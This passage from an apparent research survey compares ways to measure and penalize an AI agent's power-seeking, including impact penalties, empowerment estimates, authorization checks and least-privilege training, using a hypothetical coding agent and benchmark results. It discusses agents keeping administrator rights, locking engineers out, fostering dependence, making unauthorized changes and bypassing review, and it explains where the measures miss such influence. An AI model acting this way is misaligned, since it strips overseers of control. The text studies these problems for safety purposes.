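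AUP registers the same change only if an auxiliary goal depends on it. The change makes it much easier for the agent to delay this week's release, but no easier to keep the test server running, migrate the database or publish the documentation. Designers who write the auxiliary goals by hand will probably choose outcomes they approve of, and so leave out the goals that show what the agent could block. The human-side measure goes down because the engineers can no longer release anything by themselves, but only if the calculation includes Heitzig and Potham's small chance that the agent stops working.

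The scheduled job is harder for the agent-side measures to register. If the agent can redirect the job, AUP and empowerment both count what the agent could do with it, though starting a job takes only one step and so adds little. If the job runs by itself, the agent's later actions don't affect it, so both measures can stay unchanged while the job keeps merging code. An agent can exploit this gap deliberately. The human-side measure works the same way whichever program holds the power. If the job merges changes faster than engineers can review them, the engineers can no longer keep a change out, and their score falls.

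Cooperating agents can also hold power jointly. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated cooperated and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Measures applied to one agent at a time can miss such joint power even in a simple case. Suppose a release needs the approval of two agents. If each agent's power is calculated on the assumption that the other refuses, neither can change the outcome, so each has 0 bits, although together they control the release. Treating the pair as one agent gives 1 bit, but the designer has to know that they cooperate.

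Empowerment can measure influence over beliefs if the state includes them, although Song and colleagues write that it does not capture "indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions, and actions". Suppose the state includes what the manager believes about the old testing tool, and the agent can write a report that the tool is unsafe or one that it is safe, each convincing nine times out of ten. The choice of report then gives the agent 0.53 bits of empowerment. But the agent has those bits before it writes anything. Sending a report uses this ability without adding to it, so a penalty on gains in empowerment does not penalize it, and the score may even drop once the manager's mind is made up. AUP registers little for the same reason, unless the new belief also makes the agent's later reports more convincing. Relative reachability can register that the manager's old opinion has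 become harder to restore, but this one loss is averaged over an enormous number of states.

The human-side measure misses a different kind of influence, persuasion that only changes what the manager wants. It scores what the manager could attain under each goal they might have, and a manager who wanted to keep the old tool could still keep it. The score does fall if a false belief makes the manager worse at getting what they want, for example if they want reliable tests and now choose a tool that doesn't provide them.

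The measures detect dependence more easily because it builds slowly. While engineers check every diagnosis, the agent's choice between blaming one module and another has no lasting effect. Once they accept whatever it reports, the same choice gives it 1 bit of influence. AUP would penalize most of this gain over the months if some auxiliary goal benefits from unchecked work. Relative reachability detects only that the engineers' old skill has become harder to restore. The engineers' own score again falls only if the agent might stop working.

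Relative reachability registers the deletion of the manual release path, but not a lock on it that shuts out only the engineers. Only the human-side measure reliably registers both. AUP registers the deletion if an auxiliary goal uses the path. Empowerment usually falls, but there is an opposing effect if engineers used the path to reverse the agent's releases.

The table gives the verdicts for a perfect model, and its last column lists what the model has to contain for them to hold.

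| Source of influence | Relative reachability | AUP | Gain in empowerment | Human-side measure | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent knows the build process | No | If a goal benefits from blocking releases | Yes | Yes, if the agent might stop | Who else can run a build |
| A job it started holds the power | No | A little, if the agent can redirect the job | A little, if the agent can redirect the job | Yes, if people lose options | What the job will do |
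| The manager's beliefs change | Very slightly | Little | Little or none | Only if the manager gets worse at reaching goals | Beliefs, and how reports change them |
| Engineers depend on the agent | Lost skills only | If a goal benefits from unchecked work | Yes | Yes, if the agent might stop | Skills and habits |
| Engineers lose the manual path | If deleted, not if locked | If a goal uses the path | Usually no | Yes | Permissions, and who uses them |

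Even the human-side column depends on whose scores the designer adds up. Clark points out that an agent devoted to everybody's welfare loses very little by capturing the few people who can overrule it, because they are a small part of the total. The same applies to power. Suppose everyone in a company of 10,000 has 2 bits of power, and the coding agent reduces the five people who can switch it off to 0. The average falls by 0.001 bits, and Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse total, with ξ = 1, falls by only 0.002. A designer who cares about the off-switch therefore has to track those five people separately.

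Better data can't change a "no" in the table. Even in a perfect simulation of the company, relative reachability would not register the new build process, and the human-side measure would not register a change in what the manager wants. Fixing this requires changing the formulas, for instance by making relative reachability count gains.

The other entries depend on a model that a coding agent is unlikely to have. The agent's training data consist largely of code, logs and messages, which record a deleted path exactly but contain only hints of whether the manager trusts a tool. If the model assumes that engineers are as skilled as they were a year ago, AUP, empowerment and the human-side measure will all miss the engineers' dependence, although two of them could register it without any particular choice of goals, given an accurate model. If the model treats the scheduled job as part of the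 background, the measures won't attribute the job's power to anyone. If it covers only files, accounts and permissions, a general measure registers little more than a long list of resources would, and takes far more computation.

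## Estimating power in text and software environments

In a small gridworld, a program can list every state, try every action and compute each measure of power exactly. A coding agent works with text, shell commands and systems that other people use at the same time. Nobody can list every state of that environment or try every command, so a designer has to estimate the measure, and the estimate can fail where the exact measure would have worked.

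### What the measures need

The measures place four demands on an environment:

| Requirement | Measures that need it | Difficulty for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct states | All | Many texts describe one state, and no text describes all of it |
| A simulator | Empowerment, the human-side measure, AUP with rollouts | Live services and colleagues cannot be copied |
| Q-values for each auxiliary goal | AUP | Each goal needs its own training |
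| A no-op | AUP and any other measure with an inaction baseline | Silence and waiting have effects |

A software state can include files, database rows, documents, cached web pages, permissions and the status of running programs (Wang, 2026, *Computing with Agentic Oracles*). With 300 on/off settings there are already about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, and exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of them. The agent also sees the state only through text. A program that counts strings would treat "all 214 tests passed" and "test suite green, 214/214" as two states, although they describe the same one. It can just as easily treat two different states as one, because "all tests passed" reads the same whether the agent fixed the failing tests or deleted them.

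Some parts of the environment are easier to simulate than others. Wang notes that a local file system, a code sandbox or a fixed database is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. But a live web service may answer two identical requests differently, a write may time out, and other programs may change the same data in the meantime. The company can copy its code repository and try a command on the copy, but it can't copy the manager who reads the agent's report. Even with a perfect copy, calculating empowerment exactly requires the outcome of every sequence of commands, and 1,000 possible commands give 10¹⁵ sequences of five.

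Q-values take a lot of computation to estimate because they assume optimal action afterwards. To find out how well the coding agent could migrate the database after a given command, someone would have to train an agent for that job, or at least let one attempt it from that point. With three auxiliary goals and a session of 200 commands, comparing each command with a no-op takes 3 × 200 × 2 = 1,200 attempts, and more if each attempt is repeated to average out chance.

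The no-op requirement is complicated because an agent can change its environment by doing nothing. Suppose the manager writes, "I'll delete the old server at five unless you object." If the agent stays silent, the server disappears. AUP treats that as the neutral outcome, so it penalizes the agent for objecting, because the objection preserves a server that some auxiliary goal could use. Waiting can also let a login expire or leave a file locked while a colleague needs it.

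### AUP in a game with billions of states

Researchers tackled the problem of size first, using a video game. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. In SafeLife, an agent walks around the grid and creates or destroys cells. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments like this one.

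Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made the attempt with AUP. The gridworlds of 2019 had dozens of states, and SafeLife has billions. Giving each possible screen its own random reward would no longer work, because an agent would need far too much experience to learn the Q-values. They therefore generated one simpler auxiliary reward in three stages:

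1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, learns to reduce each screen to a single number.
2. That number becomes the auxiliary reward. A second network spends a million steps learning its Q-values.
3. The agent trains on its real task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, while the Q-values stay fixed and λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

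Nobody chose the number to mean anything in particular. In three of the four tasks, the agent earned reward for building grey cells in marked areas, and in the fourth for removing red ones. Green cells did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how much the final green patterns differed from those that would have formed without the agent. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm run without a penalty.

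| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% of the unpenalized agent's | Somewhat higher |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalized agent's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

An agent trained with a cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in two of these tasks but always earned less reward. It usually earned none when yellow cells kept appearing by themselves. A training run with the AUP penalty took eight hours on a graphics processor, compared with six without it.

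In a later comparison of settings, the default version of AUP had just over half the unpenalized agent's side effects in the first task, rather than 28 percent. Side effects tended to increase when the agent had to learn more levels, although AUP still did better than no penalty. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty helped partly by giving the agent extra guidance that sped up learning, so the benefit may not have come entirely from measuring what the agent could attain.

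They were also surprised that one auxiliary reward worked well while four or eight worked worse, since more auxiliary goals had meant fewer side effects in the 2019 gridworlds. They had no firm explanation for the reversal, but when they let the autoencoder keep more numbers per screen, the auxiliary rewards became harder to learn, which probably made the Q-values less accurate. An extra goal gives the measure another chance to detect a change, but when the Q-values are learned rather than exact, it also adds another source of error, so a designer can't assume that a longer list of auxiliary goals will make the penalty more reliable.

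SafeLife contains no people, passwords or off-switches, so the experiment provides no evidence that learned Q-values detect influence, though it shows that they can reduce damage in a very large environment. Turner and colleagues add that the Q-values may miss effects far away from the agent, and that nobody had yet tested AUP where the agent sees only part of the state. A coding agent routinely faces both conditions, since its commands affect distant machines and it sees only the output those commands return.

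In a note on a later web version of the work, Turner also warns against treating reward functions as goals. On this view, reward changes a network's habits during training rather than giving it a goal. If so, an AUP penalty teaches an agent habits suited to its training environment, and those habits may not limit a kind of influence that never came up there.

### Estimating empowerment from recordings

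Song and colleagues take a route that needs no Q-values, no-op or simulator. Their method, EELMA (short for Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), works from recordings of what an agent saw and did. It estimates effective empowerment, the information that actions carry about later states under the agent's actual policy. The calculation has five steps:

1. Pick a moment from a recording. Note what the agent observed, written o, the action a that it took, and something it observed a random number of steps later, written o*.
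2. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A pretrained language model does most of this work, and a small network then reduces the result to 32 numbers. Two descriptions of the same state should end up close together.
3. Train a network to score how well o and o* belong together. The network sees the true later observation among others from different recordings and has to pick it out. This is contrastive learning.
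4. Train a second score in the same way, but give it the action as well as the observation.
5. Subtract the first score from the second and average the differences.

The subtraction works because of what the two scores approximate after successful training. Without the action, the score approaches log₂ [P(o*|o)/P(o*)], which measures how much likelier the later observation is, given what the agent saw. With the action, it approaches log₂ [P(o*|o, a)/P(o*)]. The difference is

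log₂ [P(o*|o, a) / P(o*|o)],

which is how much likelier the action made that later observation. Averaged over many moments, this gives effective empowerment in bits.

Suppose the coding agent is at a login page. The administration panel appears next in 10 percent of all recorded cases, in 20 percent of cases that start from this page, and in 80 percent of cases where the agent also types the right password. When the panel appears, the first score is log₂ (0.2/0.1) = 1 and the second is log₂ (0.8/0.1) = 3, a difference of 2 bits. When it does not appear, the difference is log₂ (0.2/0.8) = −2 bits. Typing the right password therefore scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits on average.

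Such an average cannot fall below zero when the probabilities are exact. EELMA's estimates are sometimes negative because each score also contains a leftover term. These terms cancel only if training goes well and the network has enough alternatives to compare.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two games small enough for direct counting, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. Across game positions, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly counted values. They then had a language model reword every observation, so that the same state appeared under many descriptions. In the grid, where the true average was about 0.13 bits, counting strings gave a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA.

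EELMA's results were less clear on the reworded Tower of Hanoi. In one comparison, its error was 0.13 bits, well below the 0.44 bits for counting strings. In another, its average estimate dropped to 0.025 bits, while the directly counted value was 0.295 bits. Song and colleagues suggest that rewording is harder to undo when a description has many parts, such as the order of several disks on several rods; a description of a company's software has far more parts.

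### Results on websites and service desks

The next test used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites where agents carry out everyday tasks. Song and colleagues compared the power estimate with the agents' discounted task reward for four models that are now old: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. The rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.94 on the GitLab, Reddit and shop administration sites, but the two measures were unrelated on the shopping site. Song and colleagues think the agents could navigate that site well enough but reasoned poorly about prices.

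With only four models, correlations within one site are weak evidence, and the correlation across all four sites together falls to 0.39, partly because bits aren't comparable across sites. GPT-4o scored 0.71 bits on Reddit and 0.46 on the administration site, although it earned more reward on the administration site. A penalty with a single λ would therefore penalize the agent's Reddit work more heavily than its work as an administrator, where it could do more damage. The estimate still did better than five simpler statistics. The best of them, the variety of states that an agent visits, reached a correlation of only 0.16.

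On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the results depended on the type of business. For an airline, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, the same order as their rewards. In retail, invented tool calls raised the smaller models' scores, and the order of the scores reversed. The models completed only 3 to 7 percent of the retail tasks.

The runs in which Qwen2.5-32B left the test server inflated its score in a similar way. Over half of its visits to outside pages were to the real Reddit, but about a fifth were to blank pages, which suggests confusion more than a search for access. Both errors arise because EELMA counts any difference that actions make to later text. An error message counts as much as a database change if it is equally predictable from the action.

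In the login study from the previous section, by contrast, the score rose for an action that did extend the agent's access (0.268 bits for valid credentials, against −0.094 for invalid ones). GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, but in none of 20 runs without that memory, and GPT-4o-mini never logged in. Most of the reliable difference came from passwords. Valid usernames also scored higher than invalid ones, but the agent entered only 22 invalid usernames, too few to rule out chance. The study provides little evidence about whether agents look for credentials unprompted, because the standard instructions for WebArena include the address of the password page.

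### From an estimate to a penalty

A designer might want to subtract EELMA's score for each action from the agent's reward, but the score uses an observation from after the action. The designer could train another network to predict the average score from only the current observation and the action. Its predictions would be worst for kinds of action absent from the recordings, such as the first time an agent locks the engineers out of the release path.

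A deeper problem is that the score compares an action with what the agent usually does. Suppose typing the right password always opens the panel and nothing else does. If the agent types it with probability q, the action scores log₂(1/q). That is 3.3 bits if the agent types it 10 percent of the time, 1 bit at 50 percent, and 0.01 bits at 99 percent. The penalty would therefore almost vanish once the agent took the discouraged action nearly every time.

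Comparing the agent with a fixed reference agent that rarely logs in would avoid this, since the agent's own habits would no longer affect the comparison. Penalizing empowerment itself would also avoid it, because empowerment is calculated using the mix of actions that gives the most information about outcomes, instead of the agent's own mix. Song and colleagues calculated empowerment in their small games with an algorithm that adjusts the mix until the information stops rising. The algorithm requires the probability of each outcome after each action, so it requires the simulator that EELMA was meant to replace.

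Errors in the estimate would matter more in a penalty than in an evaluation. An average over 182 runs can show a clear difference even though the scores for individual actions are unreliable, but a per-action penalty uses the individual scores. With λ = 1, a score of −0.094 would give the agent a bonus of 0.094 points for typing a wrong password. Setting negative scores to zero would remove the bonus but leave the noise.

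The estimator also needs retraining as the agent learns, because effective empowerment depends on the agent's policy. One round takes about four hours on a single graphics processor. For WebArena, Song and colleagues estimate that this adds roughly 5 percent to the cost of collecting the recordings. That is manageable for an evaluation, but a hundred rounds during training would take about 400 hours, plus the time to record the new behaviour.

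The method is more convincing as an audit. The company could run EELMA on each week's logs and have an engineer review the highest-scoring actions. Song and colleagues describe this kind of use, where the score flags moments of unexpected access without anyone specifying what to look for. False alarms from invented tool calls would waste some of the engineer's time, but they wouldn't train the agent to do anything.

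Asking a language model to estimate empowerment is a quicker way to get a number before the agent acts. Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the definition of empowerment and statistics about each state. Its scores were 10 to 25 times the directly computed values. Part of that gap may come from a difference in units, since the prompt set a scale of 0 to 10 and the true values were fractions of a bit. A penalty may not need scores in bits, as long as they rise when the agent's options do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* shows that an AUP-style penalty can use scores from other models instead of Q-values.

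### Using beliefs instead of states

EELMA deals with hidden states by learning from text. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds the agent's uncertainty into the AUP formula instead. (A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.) The agent has a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state it might be in, and the designer supplies k auxiliary utilities uᵢ that score states between 0 and 1. The penalty is

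(1/k) · Σ |E[uᵢ under b∅] − E[uᵢ under b′]|,

where b′ is the belief after the action and b∅ is the belief after doing nothing.

Suppose a coding agent is about to run an unfamiliar script, and three utilities measure whether the agent's off-switch works, whether the database is intact and whether the documentation is online. The agent puts these at 95, 90 and 60 percent likely, and expects the script to change them to 70, 90 and 65 percent. The penalty is the average absolute change, (0.25 + 0 + 0.05)/3 = 0.1. The agent doesn't need to know what the script will do, but it needs sensible probabilities, because an agent that wrongly believes the script is harmless gets no penalty.

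This version removes two of the four requirements. The utilities describe states directly, so nobody has to learn Q-values. But the formula no longer accounts for what the agent could attain in the future, unless a designer builds that into a utility. Nayebi does this for the off-switch with a utility that depends on whether the agent would shut down if it waited and a person pressed the switch. Without such additions, the formula works more like a list of conditions to preserve, and a new password affects it only if one of the conditions concerns passwords.

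The no-op in Nayebi's one-step version is a symbol defined to leave the state unchanged. The agent can't choose it, so nobody has to decide whether silence counts as doing nothing. However, the formula therefore compares the agent's action with a world in which nothing changes. If a colleague archives a project while the script runs, the penalty includes that change along with the agent's own. The starting-state baseline has the same flaw, but here it is limited to a single step.

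Belief-based AUP is one of five terms in the agent's objective. The others reward deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth and doing the task. The task reward has the smallest weight, so no amount of it can make up for violating the other terms. Nayebi proves that an agent with this objective behaves corrigibly in a one-step game. If the agent has to learn the five terms, the bound on its chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors in the learned terms.

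The guarantee therefore depends on good estimates, which are hard to get. Nayebi says the remaining work is ordinary machine learning, and suggests computing the AUP term from distances between a language model's internal representations, which takes one pass through the network. According to Nayebi, this works for chats of about 4,000 tokens, or some 3,000 words. Agents that use tools for hours would need much richer training data, and an extension to code generation is still in progress. The method therefore does not yet cover most of what the coding agent does.

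### What a test can certify

Since estimates can be wrong, a company might want to test the finished agent for the behaviour the penalty should have prevented. Nayebi proves that no test can do this for every agent and every environment. The proof uses an agent that runs an arbitrary program, takes a forbidden action if the program halts, and otherwise does nothing wrong. A test that was always right about such agents could be used to determine whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

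The theorem covers arbitrary agents over unlimited time, including agents whose code an attacker has rewritten. It rules out a universal scanner that the company could run on any agent it buys, but not a proof that a particular simple agent is safe.

Nayebi proves, however, that if the test covers only a fixed number of steps, a program with access to random numbers can decide in polynomial time whether the agent is safe, meaning that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the agent and environment. The test can also keep the agent's weights and the users' logs private, revealing only the verdict.

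A company would probably apply this by running the agent many times and looking for violations. If the agent breaks a rule once in 10,000 runs on average, the company needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a violation. Each run also needs a copy of the environment, which again raises the problem of simulating colleagues and live services. The number of steps also has to be large enough for the influence in question to appear. A test of a few thousand tokens could catch the deletion of a release path, but not engineers slowly forgetting how to diagnose their own tests.

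### Checking what the agent changed

Some of the need for estimation disappears if the designer asks a simpler question: did the agent change anything it had no permission to change? *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark built around this question. It has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each comes with an authorization set, the exact changes that the user's request permits. A program extracts every successful change from the record of a run and subtracts the permitted ones:

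unauthorized changes = changes made − changes permitted.

The permitted changes include a few for routine bookkeeping. Any other change counts as collateral damage, even if the agent completed the task. For example, an agent that replies to a customer as requested but also comments on a linked internal ticket has made one unauthorized change. The check doesn't require a language model to judge the result, Q-values, or a prediction of the future.

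Across 11 models and 2,211 runs, 15.2 percent of runs contained unauthorized changes, as did 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the goal. In about half of the cases, the effects were visible outside the company. The rates ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both models completed most tasks. Much of the total came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two messages fit the description. In these tasks the agent is supposed to ask, and any change it makes before asking counts as a violation. Models made unauthorized changes in 38.8 percent of these runs, compared with 8.4 percent for the other tasks. Since the right response to an ambiguous request is to ask a question, these tasks are another reason to doubt that an agent's no-op can be silence.

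This check uses an authorization set, which lists what the agent may do, and counts every other recorded change. A resource penalty instead lists what to penalize. If the coding agent starts a scheduled job, deletes the manual release path or changes its permissions, the check catches it even when nobody anticipated the action.

But the check misses influence that the agent gains through permitted changes. A status report that misleads the manager passes if the agent had permission to send a report. A repair that only the agent understands passes if the agent had permission to edit the build files. Correct diagnoses also pass, though each one makes engineers a little more dependent on the agent. The count also treats all unauthorized changes equally, whether the change is an unnecessary comment on a ticket or a new administrator account.

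Writing the authorization sets takes judgement as well. Three people reviewed a sample of changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They agreed with the program on 72 of the 78 changes where they reached a clear majority, but other cases stayed contested. *Task Success Is Not Enough* leaves coding agents to future work. Those agents would need permissions for individual files and folders, and fixing a bug often requires edits that nobody could have listed before finding it. A prompt that told models to ask for confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 percent for three models, but their goal rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

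### Labelling what tools do

Another shortcut is to attach the information to the tools, which avoids writing permissions for every task. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, give each tool one of four labels. A pure tool only computes something from its inputs, a read tool looks at the state without changing it, a write tool makes a change that can be corrected later, and a destructive tool makes a change that can't be undone. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. They also record which data each tool reads and writes, and whether using it twice has the same effect as using it once.

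With these labels, a program can check a recorded run against general rules. The agent must get confirmation before a destructive action, look at data before changing it, and not repeat an action if that would create a duplicate. In one set of test tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times. Kovalenko and Redchych then trained it on examples of good conduct, which raised its success rate on such tasks from 53 to 99 percent.

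The caution carried over only partly to new tools. The trained model had learned to ask for confirmation before using tools with particular names, and it asked much less often when the names changed. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. A penalty computed outside the model wouldn't have this problem, because it can be calculated from the labels whether or not the model uses them.

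It would still depend on the labels being right. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, already lets providers label their tools as read-only or destructive. The standard treats these labels as advisory, and Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools that found them common but too coarse to show what a call does.

Reversibility is also a poor proxy for power. Suppose the company sets a penalty of 1 point for a write and 10 points for a destructive action. Creating an administrator key counts as a write because someone can revoke the key later, so its penalty is 1 point. Emailing an engineer to ask whether the agent may have the key has a penalty of 10. The labels have the same weakness as the original form of relative reachability, which counts lost options but not gained ones. A designer could add a fifth label for tools that extend the agent's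 access, but would again have to decide in advance which kinds of access matter.

Giving each tool a single label fails for a coding agent because its command line can list files, delete them or create accounts. The label would either make the agent ask permission to list a folder or let it delete one freely. The company can instead make two copies of the files and databases, run each command in one, and compare it with the other. This provides AUP's comparison with doing nothing, at least for one step and for data the company controls. The comparison would reveal a deleted release path or a changed permission before the command reached the real system. If the command sends a message, however, the copy can show only its text, and the message's influence depends on who reads it.

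## Setting the penalty so that useful work survives

Useful work also gives an agent power, so a penalty based on even an accurate measure of power will apply to useful work. Suppose a repaired test suite lets the coding agent check a database migration before running it. The repair raises the agent's value for migrating the database from 8 to 10, and its value for publishing the documentation from 12 to 13. Under the AUP formula, the penalties for the whole repair total about λ × 3/30, the same as for requesting the database password.

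Empowerment has the same difficulty. While the tests fail, the agent cannot release the software. Once they pass, it can release the software or hold it back, and that choice gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Song and colleagues' estimates of effective empowerment rose with task reward on most of their test websites, and typing valid credentials scored higher than typing invalid ones. Such an estimator cannot distinguish logging in to do an assigned job from logging in to collect access.

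A general power penalty therefore discourages anything that extends what the agent can do, including help. The penalty weight λ determines how much help remains.

### Three plans and one penalty weight

Suppose the coding agent can do nothing, repair the test suite with the access it already has, or give itself administrator rights for the repair and keep them. Keeping the rights earns slightly more reward because it speeds up later repairs. The last three columns give each plan's score, which is reward − λ × penalty.

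| Plan | Reward | Penalty | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair with granted access | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Repair and keep administrator rights | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.30 | −1.05 |

The company wants the repair with granted access, so λ has to be between 0.5 and 2. That plan beats doing nothing when 1 − 0.5λ > 0, which means λ < 2. It beats keeping the rights when 1 − 0.5λ > 1.2 − 0.9λ, which means λ > 0.5.

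If the measure instead gives the ordinary repair a penalty of 0.8 rather than 0.5, perhaps because it counts everything a working test suite makes possible, the repair beats doing nothing only if λ is below 1.25 and beats keeping the rights only if λ is above 2, so no λ satisfies both conditions. The agent keeps the administrator rights when λ is below about 1.33 and does nothing when λ is above that. No λ works once the penalty for the ordinary repair reaches 0.75, because keeping the rights then earns at least as much reward per unit of penalty as the repair does.

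In the gridworld experiments in *Conservative Agency*, the AUP agent never finished its task when λ was above 1, and it went back to pushing the crate into the corner when λ was very small. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job, so that a badly tuned agent errs towards doing too little. They also prove that λ has to grow in proportion to the task reward to produce the same behaviour. If the company decides that a repair is worth 10 points instead of 1, a λ of 0.67 has to become 6.7.

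Lindner and colleagues point out that lowering λ step by step can miss the workable range. If the ordinary repair has a penalty of 0.72, λ has to lie between 1.11 and 1.39. A designer who starts at 2 and goes down in steps of 0.5 sees the agent do nothing at 1.5 and then keep the administrator rights at 1. Turner later worried that competition gives designers reason to keep loosening the penalty until the agent is useful enough, and that a single designer who goes too far could cause the disaster that the others avoided.

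Lindner and colleagues also describe λ as the penalty weight that corresponds to an implied limit on side effects. Setting the limit directly sometimes works when no value of λ does. If the company forbids any plan with a penalty above 0.85, the agent can't keep the rights, so it chooses the ordinary repair, which has a penalty of 0.8. But the limit has to apply to every run. If it applied only to the average, the agent could keep the rights in 94 percent of runs and do nothing in the rest. Its average penalty would be 0.85 and its average reward 1.13, which is more than the 1 point it earns by behaving well every time.

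A limit doesn't solve the problem that different jobs need different amounts of power. A limit of 0.85 would stop the agent from doing a database migration that needs administrator rights, and it would allow a lot of unnecessary access during a spelling correction.

### Separating required from surplus power

Krakovna's definition of a side effect was an impact that the objective does not require. The AUP formula leaves out that condition, because nothing in its penalty refers to the task. Adding the condition back would mean penalizing only

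surplus = max(0, penalty of the plan − penalty the task requires).

If the repair requires 0.8, the ordinary repair has no surplus and keeping the rights has a surplus of 0.1. The ordinary repair then wins for every λ above 2, so raising λ further never stops the repair. The main difficulty is finding out how much a task requires.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, set the level of authority allowed without penalty separately for each task. They score each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, executing code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. A run's score for each kind is the highest score among its actions. Each task has an "envelope", the level of each kind of authority that is enough to complete it, and only authority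 beyond the envelope adds to the penalty. For example, if the agent has to read a bug report and suggest a fix, reading the file is within the envelope but editing it is not. If the agent has to copy information from one service into another, the envelope includes both outside access and writing.

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 such tasks. Completing a task was worth 0.6 points, and the penalty for excess authority had a weight of 0.2. On 500 other tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4 to 98.5 percent. Most of that gain came from finishing more tasks. Overall success rose from about 69 to 99 percent, so the penalty did not keep the model from completing tasks. Successful runs with excess authority fell from 4.6 to 0.8 percent of all runs. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they trained three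 versions and fully tested only the best one. On a smaller set of tasks, that version scored 98 percent and the other two each scored 86 percent.

The score still relies on a list of six kinds of authority, so if the agent talks a colleague into running a command, the score leaves out the colleague's authority. Because only the highest value counts, an agent that may make one change of a given size can also make a hundred without increasing its excess. A designer could apply the same subtraction to a general measure by recording the AUP penalty of a trusted solution and penalizing only what goes beyond it. That requires a trusted solution for every task, which Tu and Tu were able to supply because they generated their tasks from templates.

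Models cannot yet reliably work out what access a task requires. Tu and Tu cite AuthBench, a benchmark on which frontier models withheld some access that tasks needed and granted some that they didn't.

Testing whether agents take surplus power is easier than calculating how much power a task needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios in which an agent chooses among six tools. Every tool can complete the task, but three carry more privilege than the others, so an agent has no need to choose one of those three before trying all the weaker ones. Six of the eleven models tested did so anyway in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Temporary failures, such as connection errors, made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

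An agent can also make fewer over-privileged tool choices because it has stopped working. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) therefore measures task completion as well as tool choice. It found that showing agents how much privilege each tool carries was consistently more effective when the prompt also told them to use as little privilege as possible.

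### When agents do each other favours

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested how a penalty affects help between agents. Two agents with separate tasks share a code repository. One needs a change to a file that only the other may edit, and under the rules, such requests go to a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops responding. The file's owner can then make the change as a favour, which is within its permissions but bypasses review.

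Across four models, agents did such favours in 47 percent of tasks, although their instructions never told them to help and they earned nothing for it. In about half of these cases the other agent had asked the owner directly, and in the rest the owner volunteered. Some tasks were traps, in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's service but a more careful change does not. For example, one owner raised the maximum page size for every service from 100 to 1,000, when it could have added a separate setting for the service that needed it. In trap tasks, 43.7 percent of favours harmed an absent team. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, with almost no harmful favours.

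Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm in 200 trap tasks with one model, GPT-6 Luna. In one version, the prompt said that both agents would lose 10 points for each failed test of an absent team's service. This harm penalty cut the share of favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but it also cut the share of tasks with any favour from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. The requesting agent's success rate fell by 7 percentage points too. In one matched pair of runs, the owner made a harmless change without the penalty, but with the penalty it only endorsed the change and left it to the absent reviewer.

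Two other versions gave the agents feedback before their next task instead of a penalty. Raw feedback listed the failed tests, the error messages, who had edited which shared files, and which of those files would fix the failures if restored. Causal feedback also named the exact line or setting responsible, which a program found by restoring that item alone and rerunning the test. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

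| Condition | Favours in 200 tasks | Harmful | Harmless | Requester succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 | 77.5% |
| Harm penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 | 70.5% |
| Raw feedback | 165 | 42 | 123 | 83.0% |
| Causal feedback | 174 | 36 | 138 | 83.5% |

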